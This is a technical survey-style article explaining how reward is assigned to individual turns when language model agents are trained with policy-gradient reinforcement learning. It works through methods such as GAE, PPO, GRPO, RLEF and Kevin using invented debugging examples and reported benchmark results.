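# Credit assignment for multi-turn language model agents trained with policy-gradient reinforcement learning

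## How a multi-turn episode becomes a policy update

A language model agent works on a task in turns. The model writes a response, an outside program (the environment) acts on it and sends back a result, and the model continues from there. The environment might be a search engine, a web shop or a suite of software tests. Developers often train such agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Policy-gradient methods do this by raising or lowering the probability of what the model wrote, according to the attempt's reward.

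The hard part is deciding how well each piece of an attempt went. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the credit assignment problem as the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward. For agents, this delay can be very long. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts agent tasks at 10 to 100 or more rounds of interaction and routinely 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). Often the only feedback is a single number at the end.

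### Turns, tokens and episodes

A turn is one complete model response together with the environment's reply to it. An episode is the whole sequence of turns in one attempt. In notation close to that of Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, an episode is the list

$$\tau=(q,\;l_1,f_1,\;l_2,f_2,\;\dots,\;l_K,f_K),$$

where $q$ is the task prompt, $l_k$ the model's response in turn $k$, $f_k$ the environment's reply and $K$ the number of turns. The state $S_k$ is everything that precedes response $l_k$. The model writes each response token by token. Let $a_t$ be the $t$-th token that the model writes in the episode and $h_t$ all the text before it, replies included. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the language model seen as a probability distribution over its next token, with $\theta$ standing for the weights. Multiplying the token probabilities of a response gives $\pi_\theta(l_k\mid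 S_k)$, the probability of the whole response.

In this example, a model makes four attempts to fix the same bug, and each attempt is a separate episode. In each turn, the model submits a program, and the environment runs the tests and returns the results. The episode ends when every test passes or after the third program. The model receives a single outcome reward per episode, which is 1 if the final program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

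| Episode | Tests passed, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | – | 1 |

B and D begin with the same program, token for token.

Half of the text in such an episode may be test output, and none of it should enter the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The reason is visible in the probability of an episode:

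$$P_\theta(\tau\mid q)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(l_k\mid S_k)\;P(f_k\mid S_k,l_k).$$

The test runner's behavior doesn't depend on the weights $\theta$, so its factors drop out when we take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to $\theta$, leaving only the terms for the model's responses. A loss that included the test runner's tokens would train the model to predict test logs.

The training software keeps a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens the model wrote. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to feed the whole episode through the model once and read off the log-probabilities only at the tokens the model wrote. *What Broke & Why* (2026) includes reasoning, tool calls and the final answer among these tokens, and excludes tool results and retrieved passages. The model can still see the masked text. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which covers agents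 that query databases, keeps the database replies in the context because later turns depend on them.

*Search-R1* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search engine and reports more stable training and consistently better results with masking of tool output than without it. In *Tool-Star* (2025), where a smaller model had several tools, removing the mask made the reward collapse quickly to −1. But Xue and colleagues masked tool output and still saw training break down, because unfamiliar text in the context led the model to write increasingly improbable tokens in later turns.

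### From rewards to advantages

Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change of weights raises $J$ fastest, involves a sum over all possible episodes, which nobody can compute. The identity $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$ turns that sum into an average over sampled episodes:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big],\qquad G_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}.$$

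The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over episodes, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes token $a_t$ more likely. The reward at step $t'$ is $r_{t'}$, and the return $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards. It excludes earlier rewards because the token cannot affect them. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The formula is exact when $\gamma=1$, while smaller values give delayed effects less weight but introduce some bias.

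With $\gamma=1$, the unmodified formula gives every token of A and D a return of 1 and every token of B and C a return of 0. The update therefore reinforces every token in the successful episodes and gets no contribution from the failed ones.

Subtracting a baseline $b(h_t)$ from the return improves matters. The baseline may depend on everything before the token but not on the token itself. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, go through the short proof that this leaves the expected gradient alone:

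$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(h_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\big]=b(h_t)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)=b(h_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Subtracting a baseline that is the same for every possible next token $a$ doesn't change the expected gradient, because the tokens' probabilities always add up to one. A good baseline does reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, which is how much the estimate varies from one batch of episodes to the next.

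The natural baseline is the return one should expect from the current state. Three definitions make this precise, for a state $s$ and an action $a$, which may be a token or a whole response:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}[G\mid s],\qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[G\mid s,a],\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

$V$ is the value of the state under the current policy, and $Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ there and then following that policy. The advantage $A = Q - V$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The update should make the action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

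Nobody observes these quantities directly, so the values here are invented. Suppose the model fixes the bug in half of all attempts. It succeeds 70% of the time after a first program that passes 0.6 of the tests, and 30% of the time after one that passes none. Its chance of success is 40% after A's second program and 60% after B's. The first program that B and D share then has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. B's second program has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, because it used up a turn and fixed nothing.

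Real systems must estimate such numbers, and one way is to train a critic, a model that predicts the return from a given point in the episode. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues, combines the critic's predictions with the rewards that actually arrived:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{j\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^j\,\delta_{t+j}.$$

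Here $V$ is the critic's prediction, $\delta_t$ the reward at step $t$ plus the change in the forecast, and the hat on $\hat A_t$ marks an estimate. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate depends on later steps. At $\lambda=0$ it is $\delta_t$ alone. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the observed return minus $V(s_t)$. For episode B, with each turn as one step, $\gamma=1$ and a critic that predicts the invented values perfectly, the estimates are:

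| $\lambda$ | B, turn 1 | B, turn 2 | B, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

With $\lambda=0$ the estimates equal the true advantages, and the good opening gets its +0.2 even though the episode failed. This depends entirely on the critic. If it valued the state after the shared program at 0.4 instead of 0.7, turn 1 would get −0.1 in every episode that opened this way. At $\lambda=1$ that error does not affect turn 1's estimate, but the randomness of the later turns does. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance, since even unlimited data cannot remove it.

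### The importance ratio and clipping

Generating episodes is slow, and developers like to get several weight updates out of one batch. After the first update the model no longer quite matches the one that wrote the data. The version that did write it is the behaviour policy, $\mu$, and the importance ratio compares the two:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

If a token had probability 0.10 when the model generated it and has probability 0.15 now, its ratio $\rho_t$ is 1.5. Weighting by $\rho_t$ corrects for the old model sampling this token less often than the current one would.

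Large ratios make for large and unreliable updates. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits their effect by clipping. It maximises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over sampled steps, clip forces $\rho_t$ into the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Take the token with probability 0.10 again. If its advantage is positive, the incentive to raise its probability stops at 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it stops at 0.08. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 and the same objective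 without clipping or any other restraint −0.39.

When the advantage is negative and the ratio is far above one, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the minimum selects it and the update uses the full ratio, however large. Xue and colleagues attribute the gradient explosions in their agents partly to this case. A token that was very improbable when it was generated can have an enormous ratio after a tiny change in the weights.

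The ratio's denominator also depends on which program computes it. Training usually uses one program to generate text and another to compute updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) therefore factors the ratio into one part due to changed weights and another due to differing software. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, store each token's probability when it is generated, because recomputing it later may give a different number.

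Staleness is the number of weight updates between the model that generated an episode and the model in training. It arises, for instance, when updates continue while long episodes are still running. Off-policy drift is the growing difference between the two models' probability distributions, and several tiny updates can cause less of it than one large one. Importance ratios correct only part of this mismatch. As Hu and colleagues explain, a ratio for each token corrects the choice of that token given the stored text before it, but that text still comes from the behaviour policy. If the current model has stopped opening with the program that B and D share, their second turns begin in a state it would rarely reach, and ratios on the second-turn tokens don't correct for that. Multiplying the ratios of the whole episode would in principle, but such products are unstable. A thousand tokens with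 a ratio of 1.01 each multiply to about 21,000, and with 0.99 each to about 0.00004. Hu and colleagues keep the token ratios and derive a bound on the remaining error that grows with the square of the drift summed over the episode, so long episodes can have the largest error.

### The group baseline of GRPO

A critic for a language model is typically about as large as the model itself, and it has to learn accurate predictions for every token from a reward that arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives both reasons for dropping it. Its replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples $G$ attempts at the same task and uses their average return as the baseline. If episode $i$ has return $R_i$, its advantage is

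$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

with std for the standard deviation. Every token that the model wrote in episode $i$ gets this same number. For agents, with environment text masked out, the objective is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{t=1}^{N_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\Big],$$

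where $N_i$ is the number of tokens that the model wrote in episode $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ the importance ratio of the $t$-th of them. The original version also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model.

The four attempts at the bug, A to D, have returns 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives every turn of A and D an advantage of +1 and every turn of B and C an advantage of −1. A's opening program fails every test but still gets +1. B and D open with the same program, which gets −1 in B and +1 in D.

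Those last two would cancel if not for the factor $1/N_i$. If all the programs are equally long, the first program makes up half of D's tokens and a third of B's, so the two contributions are +1/2 and −1/3, for a net push of +1/6. A's useless opening program gets +1/3, twice as much. Training therefore favors it over the program that already passed 0.6 of the tests.

When all attempts at a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as Mishra and colleagues point out, the task contributes nothing to the update. If A and D had also failed at the last program, A's progress from 0 to 0.4 would not have affected the update.

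Despite this, GRPO worked on the problems it was developed for. *DeepSeekMath* applied it to single written answers of at most 1,024 tokens and raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The uniform score does more damage over many turns. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, it penalized sound early turns in episodes that went wrong at the end, and the model shifted towards answering in a single turn. Zhang estimates, from a scaling argument rather than a measurement, that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward the signal-to-noise ratio for one action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task.

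### What an episode's advantage contains

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, take the advantage of an episode apart at a chosen turn $k$. With $\mu_R$ for the policy's average return on the task,

$$R_i-\mu_R=\underbrace{V(S_{i,k})-\mu_R}_{\text{state already reached}}+\underbrace{Q(S_{i,k},l_{i,k})-V(S_{i,k})}_{\text{true advantage of the turn}}+\underbrace{R_i-Q(S_{i,k},l_{i,k})}_{\text{later chance}}.$$

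This is plain algebra, since $V$ and $Q$ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the middle term concerns the quality of the response in turn $k$. The state term reflects how promising the situation was before the model wrote that response, and later chance covers everything that happened afterwards. With the invented success rates, and before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the attempts that share or improve on a program come apart as follows:

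| Turn | State already reached | True advantage | Later chance | Episode's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, turn 1 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| A, turn 2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| A, turn 3 | −0.1 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B, turn 1 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| B, turn 2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| B, turn 3 | +0.1 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D, turn 1 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| D, turn 2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.5 |

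The sign is wrong whenever the sum of the other two terms is larger in magnitude than the true advantage and has the opposite sign. This happens in the first turn of A, where a poor opening gets credit for a later recovery, and in the first turn of B, where a good opening gets blamed for two failed repairs.

Averaging over many continuations of the same turn cancels the effect of later chance but not the state term. If the model continued from A's second program many times, the average result would be 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, a penalty for a repair that improved its prospects. B's second program would average +0.1, even though it made things worse. Li and colleagues call this a bias of the group baseline, which compares attempts that have already reached different states.

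The state term biases the estimate of a turn's advantage, but its expected contribution to the plain policy gradient is zero, because it depends only on what came before the response and the proof about baselines therefore applies. The term adds the same amount to the estimated advantage of every possible response in that state, so better responses still become more likely relative to worse ones over enough samples. The same holds when a task has intermediate rewards and GRPO counts rewards from earlier turns towards later ones, which Mishra and colleagues criticize. The resulting wrong signs are therefore noise in the plain gradient, but averaging that noise away takes a lot of data when two attempts rarely pass through the same state. GRPO is also not quite the plain gradient, since clipping, the division by the standard deviation and the factor $1/N_i$ all disturb the exact cancellation.

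Comparing attempts from the same state removes the state term but not the effect of later chance. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated web shop, where the task was to buy a three-pack of meat snacks in a particular flavour. Two episodes reached the same product page and clicked the correct flavour. One then completed the purchase in 8 steps, while the other went back to the search results and took 23. The method used, GiGPO, compares discounted returns from matching states and adds the result to the episode's advantage. It gave the same click +3.33 in the short episode and −1.51 in the long one.

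## One reward for the final program (RLEF)

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), short for reinforcement learning with execution feedback, tests how well a model can learn to debug its own programs from a single reward at the end. It uses Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. The paper came out in October 2024 and appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025.

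### The task and its two sets of tests

An episode runs as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a complete Python program.
2. The environment runs the program on the public tests, a few example cases. If it passes them all, the episode ends.
3. Otherwise the environment reports each failed test: the input with the expected and actual output, an error trace, or a note that the program ran out of time or memory.
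4. The model writes a new program, with the problem and all earlier programs and reports still in its context. It gets three programs at most.
5. The environment runs the last program on private tests as well, which the model never sees. The reward depends on passing both sets.

The reports print the expected outputs, so if the same tests also decided the reward, the model could earn it by copying those outputs into its next program. Private tests with different inputs prevent this. Using separate tests is also practical, because running a few public tests after every turn takes much less compute than running the full set. The evaluation problems have between one and seven public tests, with a median of one.

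The drawback of this separation is that the model can't revise a program that passes the public tests but has a bug that only the private tests catch. Passing the public tests ends the episode, and the model gets the penalty for failure.

### How the final reward reaches the first turn

The task reward $r_k$ for turn $k$ is +1 if the episode ends there and all tests pass, and −1 if it ends there and any test fails. A response without valid code gets −0.2, because early experiments produced invalid code in the turns before the last. Gehring and colleagues also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model $\pi_0$:

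$$\tilde r_k=r_k-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(l_k\mid S_k)}{\pi_0(l_k\mid S_k)},\qquad \beta=0.05.$$

RLEF computes this penalty using the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities instead of their product, because the product can push the model towards short responses.

The training algorithm is PPO with a critic, and the advantage of turn $k$ is

$$\hat A_k=\sum_{j=k}^{K}\tilde r_j-V(S_k).$$

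Without discounting, the final +1 or −1 is added in full to the sum for every earlier turn. The critic makes one prediction per turn, just before the response begins, and every token in that response gets the same advantage. The importance ratios and clipping still apply to individual tokens. Gehring and colleagues call this a token-level policy with a turn-level value function.

Take the four debugging episodes again, treat their tests as the public ones, and assume that the private tests agree. If the chance of success is $p$, a perfect critic predicts $2p-1$, because the reward is now +1 or −1. The success rates are the invented ones from before, plus 10% for the state after C's second program. Leaving out the drift penalty and PPO's rescaling of advantages gives:

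| Episode | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| B | −1 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| C | −1 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| D | +1 | +0.6 | – |

The first column is identical to GRPO's scores because all four attempts start from the same state, so the critic subtracts the same number from each. The critic helps in later turns. C gets a penalty of only 0.2 for its last failure because failure was likely by then, and D gets less credit than A for its final repair because D was in a better position beforehand. In terms of the earlier breakdown, a perfect critic removes the effect of the state already reached from the estimate, but not the effect of later chance.

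The 8B model also solved more of the test problems with a critic that predicted once per turn (16.0%) than with one that predicted at every token (13.7%). Turn-PPO and SORL later developed turn-level critics further.

### Results on CodeContests

CodeContests contains difficult problems from programming competitions, with 117 for validation and 165 for testing. Gehring and colleagues report scores as n@k, the chance that at least one of $n$ programs selected from $k$ generated ones is correct. The program from each turn counts towards $k$, so a 1@3 score comes from a single episode of up to three programs, and 10@100 allows about 33 such episodes.

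| Model | 1@3, validation | 1@3, test | 10@100, validation | 10@100, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 10.5% | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| with RLEF | 17.2% | 16.0% | 29.8% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.9% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 50.3% |
| with RLEF | 37.5% | 40.1% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

The paper's tables list the trained 70B model's 1@3 test score as 40.1%, but the running text gives 38.0%. Either figure beats the 29% of AlphaCodium, a hand-built system of prompts around GPT-4 that submitted five programs out of 100. The gain from training shrinks as the number of tries grows, from 12.6 points at 1@3 to 4.2 at 10@100. Gehring and colleagues suspect that training made the model's programs less varied, which matters more when there are many tries.

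These were expensive runs. One took about 20 hours, on 288 GPUs for the smaller model and 2,304 for the larger.

### Whether the model uses the feedback

A higher score after three programs could simply mean that the model writes better or more varied programs. Comparing it with the score from three independent attempts without feedback helps show whether the model uses the feedback. On the test set, the original 70B model solved 26.2% of problems with independent attempts and 27.4% with feedback, so feedback barely helped it. After training, it solved 30.3% with independent attempts and 40.1% with feedback.

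Gehring and colleagues then replaced the reports with irrelevant ones, taken from a faulty program for some other problem. The trained models repaired their programs much less reliably, and this loss grew with the number of turns. But the chance that at least one of ten episodes succeeded fell only slightly, because the models still tried different programs and one of them often worked. Part of the gain therefore comes from more varied retries, since the original models had often resubmitted the same program despite the reported error.

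Feedback during training matters too. An 8B model trained to make three attempts without test reports reached only 10.9% on the test set. The 70B model reached 32.9% when it was trained to write one program per problem and then allowed to revise. That gain is a little under half of RLEF's total improvement.

### Weak first attempts and later versions

Without a discount, a correct third program receives the same reward as a correct first program, so the reward may do little to encourage getting the first one right. The evidence in RLEF is mixed. After training, the 8B model's score with independent attempts fell from 11.8% to 9.7% on the test set but rose from 9.4% to 16.2% on the validation set.

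Two later projects on GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, treat this as a problem. *LEAP* (2026) attributes a large drop in early-turn success to training that favours the final result, and reserves longer episodes for harder tasks. *MusaCoder* (2026) bases the reward on the first program and uses the later turns for extra exploration. Kevin, discussed next, instead gives every attempt a discounted reward.

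Other papers kept the single reward for the whole episode but changed other parts of the method. *CWM* (2025), which presents a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta, replaces the critic with a group baseline and trains on software tasks of up to 128 turns. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) has the model predict what its program will print and uses that prediction instead of the real test report.

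### The case for single-step rewards

In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) consider most of this machinery unnecessary for code. A program's correctness depends only on the problem and the program itself, so a good enough model could write the correct program next, however bad the current draft is. They call such a task one-step recoverable and conclude that training can reward each program on its own.

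Write $x$ for the problem, $y_t$ for the program in turn $t$ and $R(x,y_t)$ for its correctness, 1 or 0. Under the best possible policy, the advantage of a program is

$$A^*(s_t,y_t)=R(x,y_t)-\max_{y'}R(x,y').$$

If every program gets its own reward, the rewards of later turns cancel out in this difference, because the best policy writes a correct program next whether the current one is correct or wrong. A correct program then has an advantage of 0, and a wrong one has an advantage of −1.

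Their method, µCode, turns this into imitation learning. It collects multi-turn episodes and trains a verifier, a model that scores a program from the problem and the code alone. For each problem, it then picks the highest-scoring program collected and trains the language model to write that program from every state in the data, so it does not need to propagate reward between turns.

Jain and colleagues got modest results from training on 374 simple Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. Their 8B model solved 62.3% of the MBPP test problems, compared with 57.7% for a model trained to imitate successful episodes and 58.9% for the untrained model. On HumanEval, another set of short exercises, their model scored 57.9%, lower than the untrained model's 60.4%. They did not train an RLEF model for comparison, so we cannot conclude from their results that single-step rewards are better than a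 final reward.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, tested the idea on harder problems. They cut stored episodes off after each turn and trained a model to write only the next program. The reward was the share of hidden tests that program passed. If the tests in the debugging example were the hidden ones, the opening program of B and D would get 0.6 in both episodes, and those of A and C would get 0. Chance in later turns would no longer affect the score. An 8B model improved from 32.3% to 38.5% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems. After three revisions it also scored higher than a model trained with multi-turn GRPO (34.9% to 30.5%), but the two had different training data, and Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a controlled comparison.

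### Where one turn is not enough

The formal definition requires only that the best policy's advantage stay within fixed bounds, which Chen and colleagues give as −1 and 0. If an episode has a single final reward of 0 or 1, all values lie between 0 and 1, so these bounds hold in every task, even one where a single mistake makes success impossible. The argument depends on a stronger assumption, that earlier turns change neither the best next response nor its chance of success.

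Gathering information breaks this assumption. Suppose an agent has two turns to repair a program whose bug shows up only in a log file. A guess succeeds 20% of the time, and a failed guess teaches it nothing. If it reads the log first, its repair succeeds 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the comparison is typical:

| First action | Reward for that turn alone | Chance of success in the episode |
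|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 |
| Read the log | 0 | 0.9 |

The final reward favours reading the log over guessing, unlike a single-step reward. The guess's advantage is still only −0.54, well within the bounds. A competition problem is different because its statement is supposed to contain everything the program needs.

Even in coding, the model being trained may be unable to write a correct program that the best possible policy could write in one turn. Chen and colleagues grouped problems by how often the model that generated the stored episodes had solved them. On problems it had solved in 25% to 50% of episodes, single-step training raised the score from 30.1% to 57.4%. On problems it had solved in less than 25% of episodes, the score rose only from 2.1% to 7.9%.

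Misleading feedback can lead a model to make its program worse. When Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, their trained model's score fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight revisions because it changed correct programs to satisfy the wrong tests. Adding such faulty feedback to the training data fixed much of this problem, and the score then rose to 50.5% over eight revisions.

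### RAGEN and the echo trap

Some mistakes in the puzzle Sokoban cannot be undone, because the player can push boxes towards their targets but never pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) used Sokoban and three other environments to study training on the return of whole episodes. The others were Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses ice and often slides sideways, a simulated web shop, and a single-turn choice between two slot machines. It trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters, or 3 billion for the shop, using both PPO and GRPO. Each batch had 16 attempts at each of eight tasks.

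On Sokoban and the slot machines, performance improved at first and then collapsed. Before training, the model gave varied reasons for preferring the machine named Dragon or the one named Phoenix. By step 150 it produced near-identical sentences saying it would choose Dragon, without giving a reason. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. Training reinforces a phrase that happened to earn reward, the model then generates more episodes containing it, and the alternatives disappear. Dragon did pay more on average, so the reward could not penalise choosing it without a reason.

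A drop in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task was an early sign that training was failing. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped at step 40, while the average reward held up until step 90. Sudden jumps in the size of the gradient came later, and training rarely recovered from them. PPO lasted longer than GRPO on Sokoban and the slot machines but did worse on Frozen Lake, probably because the random slides made returns hard for the critic to predict.

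To prevent collapse, StarPO-S trains only on the tasks with the largest spread of rewards, by default the top quarter. It also uses a critic, drops the penalty for drifting from the original model, and allows larger increases in the probability of good tokens before clipping. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping three quarters of the tasks delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it for the whole run. Although training was more stable, the agents still performed poorly. StarPO-S solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles, while a model that imitated solutions found by a search program solved 74.6%.

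Poor credit assignment between turns cannot be the whole explanation for the echo trap, since the slot-machine task has only one turn and collapsed too. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation. When all attempts at a task earn similar rewards, the task contributes little to the gradient, but the terms that keep the model near its starting point or keep its output random stay just as strong, regardless of the task. The model can then drift towards stock reasoning that hardly depends on the task, and measures of randomness in the output do not detect this because the wording still varies.

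Filtering by reward spread also helped here, raising a 3-billion-parameter model's best Sokoban score under PPO from 12.9% to 28.9%. But on Frozen Lake the benefit disappeared when at least 80% of the moves were random. A large spread of rewards then mostly reflects luck, so filtering by it no longer selects the tasks the model can learn from.

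## A discounted reward for every repair attempt (Kevin)

RLEF adds the same final reward to every turn, so a failed program on the way to a solution gets the full reward for solving the task. Kevin scores every program and credits each turn with its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained Kevin to write GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for its graphics processors, starting from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The ICLR conference version of *Kevin* (2026) has the same main results.

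The tasks come from the benchmark KernelBench. Each task gives the model a short reference program written with the machine-learning library PyTorch, and the model must write a kernel that computes the same result faster. Kevin trained on 180 tasks. Half are single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, and half are sequences of operations that a good kernel can fuse into one.

In each turn, the model writes a kernel. The environment compiles it, compares its output with the reference on random inputs and, if the output is correct, measures its running time. The next prompt contains the error message or, if the kernel was correct, its speedup and a remark that it can be made faster. Kevin's episodes therefore continue after a correct kernel, whereas the debugging example stops there. Each training episode has four turns.

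### The kernel score

The score of the kernel in turn $k$ is

$$r_k=\begin{cases}0.3+\dfrac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}} & \text{if the kernel is correct,}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $T$ stands for running time. A correct kernel that is exactly as fast as PyTorch scores 1.3, and one that is twice as fast scores 2.3. The weight of 0.3 came out of small experiments. With a weight of 1, the model concentrated on correctness and made little effort to find faster kernels, and the reward levelled off and then fell. With a weight of 0 it levelled off too.

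Rewarding raw speedup is risky because some operations leave far more room for improvement than others, and a single odd timing can produce a huge score. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with four fixed levels: −1 for an incorrect kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if it clearly beats ordinary PyTorch and 3 if it also beats PyTorch's own compiler. The model trained on these levels beat the compiler on 96.8% of KernelBench tasks, compared with 60.4% when trained on raw speedup. Kevin normalises returns within each task, which probably makes it less exposed to differences between operations but doesn't protect it from odd timings within a task. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose method closely follows Kevin's, caps the speedup at 3.

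### One training sample per turn

QwQ-32B reasons at length before it answers, and a few turns can fill 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Kevin drops the reasoning of earlier turns from the context and keeps the kernels, the test results and the model's short summary of its changes. The context in turn 3 therefore does not simply continue the context from turn 2, so one pass over a long transcript would not reproduce the model's context at each turn.

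Kevin therefore splits an episode of $n$ turns into $n$ training samples. Each sample contains the context for that turn and the model's response, including its reasoning, and has its own return. A task with $m$ episodes gives $mn$ samples. Kevin applies GRPO to these samples, computing their advantages from the mean and standard deviation of all $mn$ returns for the task. The final run used 16 episodes of four turns per task, giving 64 samples, and eight tasks per batch.

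### Which scores a turn should receive

Baronio and colleagues first tried two simpler schemes. One gave each turn only the score of its own kernel, so a failed kernel that led to a fast one earned nothing. The other gave every turn the best score in the episode. Their earlier blog post, *Kevin-32B* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), explains that this reward did not show which revision had helped. The second scheme also wasted data, because any turns after the best kernel had to be thrown away.

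The discounted return lies between the two. It can add up the later scores or take the largest:

$$G_k^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{j=k}^{K}\gamma^{\,j-k}r_j,\qquad G_k^{\text{max}}=\max_{j\ge k}\gamma^{\,j-k}r_j.$$

The discount $\gamma$ applies once per turn here, not once per token. At $\gamma=0$ both formulas give each turn its own score.

The blog post describes an episode on LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the values inside a neural network. The first kernel was slower than PyTorch, and the second was more than four times faster. The model then attempted a harder optimisation, failed twice and got it working in turn 5. Applying each scheme to these speedups gives the following returns:

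| Turn | Speedup | Own score | Best score | Sum, 0.4 | Sum, 0.8 | Max, 0.4 | Max, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6x | 0.90 | 9.91 | 2.98 | 8.62 | 1.83 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 4.27x | 4.57 | 9.91 | 5.20 | 9.64 | 4.57 | 5.07 |
| 3 | failed | 0 | 9.91 | 1.59 | 6.34 | 1.59 | 6.34 |
| 4 | failed | 0 | 9.91 | 3.96 | 7.93 | 3.96 | 7.93 |
| 5 | 9.61x | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 |

Both failed attempts get some credit for the final kernel under any of the discounted schemes. Summing rewards with a discount of 0.8 gives all five turns fairly similar returns, much as if they shared one reward, while a discount of 0.4 spreads the returns further apart.

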